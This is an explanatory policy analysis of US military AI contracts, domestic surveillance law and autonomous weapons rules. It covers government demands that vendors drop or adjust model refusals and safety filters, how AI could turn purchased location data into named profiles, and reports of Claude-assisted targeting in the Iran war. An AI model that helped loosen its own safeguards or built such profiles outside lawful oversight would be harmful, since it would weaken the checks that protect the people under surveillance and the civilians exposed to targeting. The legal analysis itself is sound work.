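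The War Department released only the phrase "lawful operational use" for the eight agreements of May 2026. Oracle (2026) announced its own deal as being for "lawful use", without "operational". If that word appears in the contracts, it might exclude some uses, such as using a model to train another one, but a press officer could equally have added it for style.

Civilian agencies initially took the same position but later moved away from it. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft gave the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It also prohibited an AI system from refusing work because of the company's "discretionary policies", but did not require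 anyone to retrain a model. Under that wording, a company would presumably have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests but could have kept refusals trained into the model.

After industry objected, GSA, a civilian agency, redrafted the clause in June to limit the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. It still overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it also lets the government suspend a model at any time and gives companies seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. Google, by contrast, has reportedly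 promised to help the Pentagon adjust safeguards on request.

### Who could notice a breach, and what they could do

A company cannot act on a breach it does not know about. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov. OpenAI can see more, through its cleared staff and the classifiers (software that sorts requests by type) in its safety stack. But a classifier may be unable to determine why somebody wants a list of names summarised, and a cleared engineer who understands the purpose may not be allowed to explain it to the executives who would decide how to respond.

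Under a FAR contract, a company that discovers a forbidden use can file a claim with the contracting officer and then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. It generally has to keep performing in the meantime, and the usual remedy is money. That remedy suits an unpaid invoice much better than a forbidden use, because a company whose model the Pentagon misuses still gets paid and would struggle to show a financial loss. The company could perhaps argue that use outside the licence infringed its copyright, but 28 U.S.C. 1498 limits it to money there too. Under an other transaction, the company has whatever dispute procedure it negotiated. A person the military wrongly watched could not normally sue on the contract and would need a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

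OpenAI is too confident when it says that it could respond to a government breach by terminating, "as with any contract". The standard commercial clause gives the government the right to terminate, so a supplier needs either a term that lets it do the same or a very serious breach by the government. Clause 2(c) of NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block a system the military depends on, which is hard to reconcile with a right to withdraw during an operation. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials were ready to use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. Even an uncontested termination would come after the use that the company objected to.

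Technical safeguards such as filters can block a use before it happens, whereas a contractual promise only lets the company complain afterward. Tillipman therefore thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be its most meaningful protection, but she notes that nobody outside the deal knows what happens when the stack blocks something lawful. She reads Hegseth's January instruction against restrictive usage policies as covering filters as well as contract terms. OpenAI says it controls the stack, but the contract language it has published does not mention the stack. Altman told employees that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That sounds more like bargaining power than a legal right, and it would shrink if a competitor offered an equally good model with fewer safeguards.

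The former CIA lawyer would instead write the limits as procedures. The company could review new kinds of use before they start and withdraw its product from those it rejected, and people would have to take a meaningful part in decisions about autonomous weapons. This would avoid arguments about what is lawful. But it would also give a private company something close to the veto that Google signed away and that Michael regards as unacceptable, so the Pentagon's current leadership seems unlikely to agree to it.

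### The ordinary ways to end a relationship

The Pentagon had several ordinary ways to stop buying Claude without a supply-chain designation. They differ mainly in how much the government must prove. The table gives the usual FAR rules.

| Way out | What the government must do | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | Let the term end or decline an option; no reason needed | Loses future work under that contract |
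| Termination for convenience | Send written notice; a court will rarely interfere without bad faith | Gets paid for work done and reasonable costs of stopping, but not for lost profits |
| Termination for cause, or default | Show a failure to perform, usually after giving notice and time to fix it | May owe the government money; can appeal, and a wrongful termination normally becomes one for convenience |
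| Suspension | Have adequate evidence of serious misconduct and an immediate need to act; the company can respond afterwards | Gets no new federal contracts, usually for up to 12 months unless legal proceedings begin |
| Debarment | Give notice of the facts, allow 30 days to respond and prove the grounds by a preponderance of the evidence | Gets no new federal contracts, usually for up to three years |

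Other transaction agreements follow their own termination terms. When a civilian contract is terminated for cause, GSA's new clause caps what the company owes for removing its model at 25 percent of the affected order.

The government must follow stricter procedures for actions with wider consequences. If it lets a contract lapse, the company loses only that contract, whereas debarment excludes the company from new business with the whole executive branch. The rules therefore allow debarment only to protect the government, not to punish a company. The usual grounds include fraud and serious failure to perform. Refusing to sign a new term does not fit these grounds well, because the refusal does not breach an existing agreement.

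TechNet and other trade associations argued that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without following these steps. They relied on *Old Dominion Dairy*, a 1980 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. It held that a contractor had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the government damaged its business with accusations about its honesty. The government replied that it had only kept Anthropic's software out of the department's contracts and had not barred the company from its trade. The same court ruled for the government in September. Later sections cover the exclusion and its legal basis. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that the decision will make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department.

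None of the litigation threatened the Pentagon's ordinary right to change suppliers. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the California judge who struck down the other designation left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. NSPM-11 now orders agencies to end some contracts, but it does not replace the procedures in the table.

### Can contracts do the work of public rules?

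Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract" and thinks it cannot do what the government asks of it. The government and AI companies negotiate the terms on military AI in private, and those terms bind only the parties that signed them. Statutes, by contrast, are debated in public, apply to everyone and stay in force until Congress changes them. She thinks contracts are the wrong way to set rules on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and the oversight of intelligence agencies.

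One argument for contracts is that they are fast, specific and voluntary. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their deal in a few days and fixed its surveillance terms within a few more, while Congress can take years to settle a single definition. They also dealt with commercially bought data in one sentence that applied to one product. Each side could walk away from the deal, which a regulation would not allow.

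Negotiating quickly had a drawback here. Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and it was corrected because users and employees protested, which they could do only because OpenAI had published some of the text. Outsiders cannot press for a correction to the xAI terms. Specificity is a better argument for contracts. A contract can set testing, data handling and notice periods for a particular model, which no statute could sensibly do, and the sentence on bought data may well protect Americans more than current law does.

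The reply's weakest point is its claim that these contracts are voluntary. A company can decline a contract, but Hegseth had fixed the key term for the whole department before the talks with Anthropic broke down, and Anthropic received a supply-chain designation after declining, which other suppliers will have noticed. Even a freely negotiated limit applies only to one company's product, not to the practice itself, and better drafting cannot fix that. If one company prohibits mass surveillance, the Pentagon can use another company's model for it, and the people under surveillance are no better off.

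Michael and Tillipman both think private companies should not write the military's rules. Michael concludes that contracts should therefore permit everything the law permits, which would be reasonable if the law already dealt with these uses of AI. Tillipman thinks it mostly doesn't, and wants Congress and the courts to set the rules. If she is right about the law, an any-lawful-use clause removes the companies' limits before Congress or the courts have replaced them.

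GSA's clause suggests a partial solution. The agency published its drafts, took comments twice and dropped its broadest demand, so the process had some of the openness that Tillipman finds missing from the Pentagon's deals. GSA can still easily rescind the terms because it issued them as a class deviation, though it plans a formal rulemaking. Congress could make such terms last longer by writing them into statute and using contracts to carry them out. A bipartisan Senate bill from October takes this approach to security reporting. It would require the Pentagon to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill would not settle what the Pentagon may do with those companies' models.

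## What domestic surveillance with AI does current law permit?

An any-lawful-use clause permits whatever surveillance of people in the United States the law permits. The legal limits come from the Fourth Amendment, several statutes, an executive order and a Pentagon manual. Most restrict how an agency obtains information, and far fewer restrict how it uses information it already holds, where a frontier model is most useful. Some protect only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and most American companies.

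### The Fourth Amendment and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by any government agency, including the military, and protects most people inside the country whatever their nationality. Police usually need a warrant before they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. But for decades this protection did not extend to records that a company held. The Supreme Court reasoned in two cases from the 1970s, on bank records and dialled telephone numbers, that people who share information with a company give up their claim to keep it from the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

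The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. Following someone for a long time used to be so expensive that police rarely did it, and the Court refused to let cheaper tracking take away the privacy people had as a result. But it said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, so intelligence agencies could still argue that the decision did not apply to them.

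In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the protection extends to a few hours of phone location records. *Carpenter* already covered days or months of records, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the crime. Google's records logged each phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with the result.

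In both cases the police compelled a company to hand over records. Neither case involved an agency that bought them, and the language in *Chatrie* supports both sides of the argument over whether a purchase requires a warrant. Kagan wrote that the intrusion occurs when police "demand the information", which describes a court order better than a sale. But she also wrote that officials should not have free access to the most private parts of people's lives, "[w]hatever the form of an attempted incursion". That is hard to reconcile with a rule that an agency can avoid a warrant by paying. The legal case for warrantless purchases of location data is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, but no Supreme Court decision prohibits them.

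The Pentagon has maintained for years that it can buy the same data anyone else can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data, and that it had approved searches of Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years. In letters that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that it bought records of domestic internet traffic. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence wrote that he knew of no law or ruling that required a court order for such purchases. These statements predate *Chatrie*, and the department does not appear to have published a new position since.

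### The surveillance act and the lapse of section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, to intercept someone's calls or messages, an agency must generally show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Deliberate surveillance without statutory authorization is a crime. But FISA usually doesn't cover buying existing records from a data broker, because the sale involves no interception. The Stored Communications Act bars phone and internet providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but most brokers get their data from apps and advertising exchanges, which the act largely does not cover. Critics call this gap the data-broker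 loophole.

Congress added section 702 in 2008 as an exception to the rule that each target required a separate court order. The court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies chose their own foreign targets abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). American communications companies then had to hand over the targets' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies could not target anyone in the United States, but they also collected messages that Americans sent to targets.

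Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had been close to a three-year renewal until Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that Pulte would turn the data against Trump's opponents. The Senate then blocked one extension by 52 to 47, and the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198.

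Collection has nevertheless continued. A transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and lawmakers say the court issued a one-year approval in March. The Brennan Center, a research and advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Some members of Congress doubted that companies would cooperate that long. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the legal theory untested, and that his Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, warned that providers would stop supplying data if they lost their legal immunity.

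Both worries seem overstated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition rule also preserves the immunity, and that the surveillance court enforced a similar rule in 2008 after an earlier statute expired. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that advocates on all sides expected companies' legal challenges to fail.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will have to seek individual FISA orders once the March approval expires. The repeal also covered neighbouring sections that required a court order before an agency could target an American abroad. Existing orders under those sections continue, but new targeting of Americans overseas appears to depend again on the attorney general's approval, a weaker safeguard.

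Supporters want to renew section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January. Senator Mike Rounds plans to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Himes, who is likely to chair the committee next year, expects "a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Himes and Warner as the leading Democrats pushing for a vote before the new Congress arrives. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include section 702 in the bill. The law was still lapsed on December 4.

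The most contested step in domestic surveillance is searching messages already collected. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office called the rise of about a third from 2024 to 2025 a slight increase. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI has failed to track all its searches.

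Opponents of a warrant requirement argue that the government may read what it lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compares these searches to an FBI agent getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. It also notes that the surveillance court has held four times that a search of this data is not a separate Fourth Amendment event. A federal district court in New York disagreed in 2025, in *Hasbajrami*. It was the first court to require a warrant, and the case was on appeal as of March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The tax comparison seems weak, because people knowingly send their returns to the government, whereas an American writing to a friend abroad does not know that the friend is a target.

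AI makes it less clear what counts as a search. Section 702 defined a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications. A model that reads the whole collection and reports whatever looks suspicious could flag Americans without anyone entering an American's name. The March approval is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the current procedures address this. EPIC (2026) warns that the government wants to use AI on section 702 data and information from brokers.

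### The order, the manual and two older statutes

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the basic charter for the intelligence agencies. They may collect information about U.S. persons only under procedures approved by the attorney general, and inside the country they must use the least intrusive technique feasible. For the Pentagon's intelligence components, including the NSA, most of those procedures are in DoD Manual 5240.01 of 2016. A component may collect the information only for an authorised intelligence mission, and only if it fits one of the manual's permitted categories. One category is publicly available information, which includes anything the public can buy. Some brokers offer location tools mainly to governments, and it is debatable whether those tools count as publicly available.

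The manual does restrict bulk purchases. If the volume and sensitivity of the data about U.S. persons raise "special circumstances", the head of the component or a delegate must decide whether to authorise the collection and whether to add safeguards. Components also may not collect information solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects. But government officials make all these decisions, and neither document gives an individual a right to sue. The president can amend the order at any time, and the secretary of defense can revise the manual with the attorney general's approval.

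The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to federal agencies generally and protects citizens and permanent residents. An agency must publish a notice before it keeps a system of records that it retrieves by name or another personal identifier. It may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute authorises it, the person authorises it, or the records fall within the scope of authorised law enforcement. Agencies can exempt classified systems from several other duties, including the duty to show people their own files. They can also share records for a published "routine use", and they have often defined these uses broadly.

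The act can still stop a project. In June, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the Trump administration's expansion of a federal database with Social Security and citizenship records. She found that the expansion violated privacy protections Congress had enacted to prevent such a clearinghouse. Lau and colleagues report that states had already used the database to cancel the registrations of voters it wrongly flagged as noncitizens. But the public knew about that project, and a person whose record was in a classified database would struggle to show a court that the record existed.

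The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed services to enforce civilian law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. It prevents soldiers from making ordinary arrests or searching homes, but it does little to restrict data analysis. When deciding whether the act was violated, courts have mostly looked for direct participation in law enforcement, and a separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 271, lets the military give civilian police information it collects in normal operations. The act also does not apply to the FBI, immigration agencies or National Guard troops under a governor's command.

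### From a purchased file to a named person

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence component is looking for foreign agents near a naval base. It buys a year of phone-location and web-browsing records for the surrounding city. The records list people by advertising identifier, not by name. The component then uses a frontier model to turn the records into profiles.

| Step | Warrant or court order | Approval inside the government | What AI changes |
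|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the records | None on the Pentagon's reading; open to challenge after *Chatrie* | Authorised mission; a senior official's decision if "special circumstances" exist | Little, except that the data is worth more |
| Store and sort them | None | The manual generally allows up to five years to decide what to keep | Cost: a model can sort data that was too messy to use |
| Match devices to names | None | A documented reason for searches meant to reveal U.S. persons; Privacy Act notice if the agency retrieves files by name | Cost and scale: everyone in the file, not a few suspects |
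| Add browsing and infer religion, politics or health | None | The limits on First Amendment records and monitoring | Scale, and new sensitive facts that no broker sold |
| Search section 702 messages for a name | None, except under *Hasbajrami* | Court-approved search procedures | Possibly the legal category, if the model's reading is not a "query" |
| Demand missing location records, or intercept new messages | Yes: a warrant or a FISA order | Senior sign-off on the FISA application | Nothing in law, though a profile may help to show probable cause |
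| Send the profile to the FBI | None | Rules on sharing information about U.S. persons | Speed, including for mistakes |

An analyst who knows where a phone is at night and during work hours can usually identify its owner from property records and a staff directory. An analyst might identify a few people a day this way, while a model can attempt it for everyone in a city and also read each person's browsing history. The internal approvals work much better for an agency that searches Americans' locations five times in thirty months than for one whose software searches them continuously.

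A judge doesn't have to see any of this until the agency demands more records or intercepts messages. If the model confuses two people who share a house, that error may reach the FBI without anyone outside the executive branch checking it.

In most of these steps, AI changes the cost and scale of surveillance but not its legal category. The Privacy Act could even apply less often, because an agency can use a model to find people who fit a description without retrieving a file by name. AI may, however, change the constitutional analysis. The decision in *Carpenter* rested partly on cost, so a lawyer could argue that linking a city's records is itself a search, even if the agency acquired each record lawfully. The surveillance court's rulings on section 702 searches weigh against this argument, which would be much stronger if the appeals court upheld *Hasbajrami*.

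### Anthropic's claim and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic made essentially this argument in February, in a statement defending its two contractual prohibitions. The company wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. It argued that, to the extent that this is legal, the law has not caught up with the technology. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal.

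The two sides seem to mean different things by "mass surveillance", and no statute settles which meaning is correct. The Pentagon is right that FISA makes it a crime if the term means intercepting Americans' messages in bulk, but no statute clearly prohibits buying records about a whole city and linking them to names, which the term could also mean. The government's lawyers have also taken a narrow view of what is unlawful, arguing in the *Chatrie* litigation that police had not needed a warrant even to compel Google to hand over location records.

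Anthropic's version also needs correcting, because Congress did write a law with this danger in mind. It passed the Privacy Act largely because it feared that government computers would combine scattered records into dossiers. The problem is more that the Act's exceptions are wide and people can rarely find out about violations. *Chatrie*, decided four months after Anthropic's statement, has also narrowed the gap somewhat.

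The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to want commercial location data. Wyden and 13 other legislators cited a US Central Command document confirming that adversaries had used such data to track American personnel in war zones, according to Lau and colleagues. The military would struggle to learn what its enemies can see if it never looked at the data itself. A loosely worded ban on mass surveillance might hinder that work, and the department would have to argue with a supplier about what the ban means. This is a better objection to Anthropic's prohibition than the claim that the law already covers the problem. The assurance that nobody intends mass surveillance may well be sincere, but it does not bind future secretaries.

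### Proposed remedies

Most of the proposals would regulate the data and leave AI itself alone. The libertarian Cato Institute recommends four steps:

- limit what the government may do with data it already holds;
- stop agencies from buying bulk data through brokers;
- reform section 702 and similar programmes;
- require warrants, subpoenas or similar approval before agencies use intrusive technology.

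For the first step, Cato points to CIPSEA, a 2002 statute on federal statistics. It bars agencies from disclosing data they collected for statistical purposes in a form that identifies someone, unless that person consents. A similar limit on other government data would apply at the linking stage, where current law is weakest. It would also block some useful work, such as comparing travel and financial records to find a foreign agent, so Congress would probably have to write narrow exceptions.

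More than 25 civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked Congress on November 12 to require a court order before agencies search Section 702 data for Americans' private communications. They also want to close the data-broker loophole. Some bills before Congress contain versions of these proposals. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that the proposed warrant requirement would protect only U.S. persons.

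A warrant rule suits searches for a known person better than bulk purchases of data. The agency in the example does not yet have a suspect, so it could not show probable cause before buying the data. A strict rule would therefore end that kind of search, which privacy groups might welcome. Congress could instead let agencies examine records without names and require a court order before they identify anyone, much as Google gave the police anonymous data before revealing names in *Chatrie*. Such a rule would only work if it also barred agencies from letting the model work out names without an order, because a year of location records can identify most people even without names.

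## What does current law require for AI in weapons and targeting?

No federal statute prohibits lethal autonomous warfare, though Anthropic's contract terms prohibited both it and mass surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not ban weapons that find and attack targets by themselves either. The law of armed conflict applies to every use of AI in war, but more specific rules depend on what the AI does.

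| Use of AI | Main rule | Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Senior officials must approve it before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies | Directive 3000.09 | The secretary of defense or the deputy, who must then notify Congress |
| A model that recommends targets to people | No special approval for AI; commanders must take feasible precautions to spare civilians | The law of armed conflict | States, by treaty or long practice |
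| Nuclear command | AI should not weaken the need for human action to carry out a president's order | A statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025 | Congress |

### Which weapons are autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon by what its operator does, not by how advanced the technology is. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, as long as the operator decides which to attack. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile that a pilot fires at one truck is semi-autonomous,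 while a drone that finds and attacks any tank of that model on its own is autonomous.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes it as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment is also broader than control, so an officer who decides when, where and why to release a drone may have exercised enough judgment even if the drone picks the target.

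The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the previous version. A Pentagon official cited in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstated the rule in June by saying that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

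The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard objects that the directive could facilitate these weapons instead of controlling them. A stricter standard would be hard to write, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But the officials who approve a weapon also decide what is appropriate for it, so that standard alone would rarely force them to reject one. The technical requirements are firmer. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The military must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it, and operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

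Some of these requirements would be hard for a frontier model to meet. The directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is difficult with a model whose internal workings are opaque. Before fielding a weapon, the military must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. A developer can correct a model by training it further, but each changed version would need new tests and, if it differed substantially from what officials had approved, a new senior review. This work would be hard to fit within Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

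### The senior review and its exceptions

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the testing is strict enough for the harm a mistake could do, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The senior review does not apply to:

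- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people;
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber weapons. The cyber exclusion probably matters most for frontier AI. An AI agent that breaks into an air-defence network and shuts it down needs no review under the directive, however little a person supervises it. Early research is also exempt, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. But a prototype weapon needs approval once troops use it in operations,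 even if the Pentagon bought it under a prototype agreement.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but its separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. Little is known about how often officials have used the review or the waiver. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still experimental in 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were subject to the review.

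### Notice to Congress and the missing update

Congress has not turned the directive's standards into law, but it does require the Pentagon to report on them. Under section 251 of the defence act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. The fiscal 2025 act added an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires written notice to the committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon and an estimate of how long the waiver will last. The section also added legal reviews to the annual report.

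None of this lets Congress block a waiver in advance. A weapon could go into combat, and a short war could end, before the committees heard about the waiver. Section 1061 does cover "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid the reporting requirement by reissuing the policy under a new number. But if a secretary abolished the senior review, the Pentagon would only have to report that change, because there would be no review left to waive. A lawyer could also argue that Section 1061 doesn't cover waivers by Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, because the statute refers to waivers "under" the directive and the board gets its authority from his January memorandum.

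The update to the directive that Trump ordered in NSPM-11, with yearly reviews to follow, has still not been made public. The 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force, and outsiders cannot say what the new version will change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in June how a rewrite on a "compressed" schedule would prevent friendly fire and protect allies. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together its scattered drone programmes by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes deadlines that officials issued on November 30. None of the deadlines in the article concerns the directive.

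The main objection to relying on a directive is that the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) also points out that the current version is valid for ten years at most. One advantage is that the department can revise it quickly, which matters if, as Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Horowitz is not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust seems justified for failures that would hit American troops, but less so for those that would kill foreign civilians, whose deaths have smaller consequences for the military. Horowitz also thinks it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions on the use of force into statute, which a pending Senate bill would partly do.

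### Nuclear command

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section uses "should not" and has no penalty, so it is closer to a commitment than a prohibition.

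It also covers carrying out a decision more clearly than the information used to make it. A model could summarise missile warnings for the president without removing any human step from the launch process, and a false summary might be as dangerous as a faulty launch system. The Biden framework also covered the steps that inform the decision, but Trump rescinded it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the same commitment, which a later administration could drop. Directive 3000.09 does not exclude nuclear weapons, so an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead would presumably need the senior review. Software that only analyses warnings would not, because it is not a weapon.

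### When a model recommends and a person decides

If a model suggests targets and an officer approves them, the main limits come from the law of armed conflict, a body of treaties and custom. Commanders may attack only military targets. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to verify the target. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol that sets out these duties in most detail, but it accepts the basic rules as binding custom. In the Pentagon's view, these rules impose duties on people, not machines, so an officer cannot leave compliance to the software.

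The same protocol requires states to review new weapons for legality, and the Pentagon does this under its own directives. Its lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at military targets. These reviews cover weapons and weapon systems. A program that recommends targets may not count as either, so a command centre could start using it without a legal review.

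Directive 3000.09 has the same gap. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the Pentagon appears to treat targeting software as one of these. That reading can be disputed, because the military's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs, and the directive lists finding and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. But even if the software were classed as a semi-autonomous weapon, it would be exempt from the senior review, though it would have to meet the rules on testing, training and clear interfaces.

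CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by changing the definition. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, so the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that sends drones to attack targets it has chosen, though the present definition arguably does so already. It would not obviously cover a program that needs an officer's approval for every suggestion, since that approval is a further intervention. Just Security also recommends tightening the directive's definitions but says they don't need an overhaul. Neither change would create a rule on how much time or information the officer needs.

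Anthropic's prohibition probably would not have closed this gap either, because it concerned lethal autonomous warfare and the company's defence policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military used this kind of software on a very large scale in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Senior officials said that Palantir's Maven Smart System identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. These claims differ because a suggested target may not be attacked, and neither figure shows how many suggestions officers rejected. A thousand targets in a day averages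 one every 86 seconds, but this reveals little about how carefully anyone examined a particular site, because many officers presumably worked in parallel and may have checked some of the targets before the war.

On that first day, a missile hit a primary school in the southeastern city of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths, most of them children, while Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 civilian deaths. The Decoder reports about 120 deaths, counting only children. Two US officials told The Intercept that investigators' preliminary finding was that the United States carried out the attack, which contradicted earlier statements by Trump.

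Accounts of how it happened come from press reports that mostly cite unnamed officials. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. Military Times cites former military officials who blamed people, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data in Maven. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also cites ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as causes.

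Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. That is plausible because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

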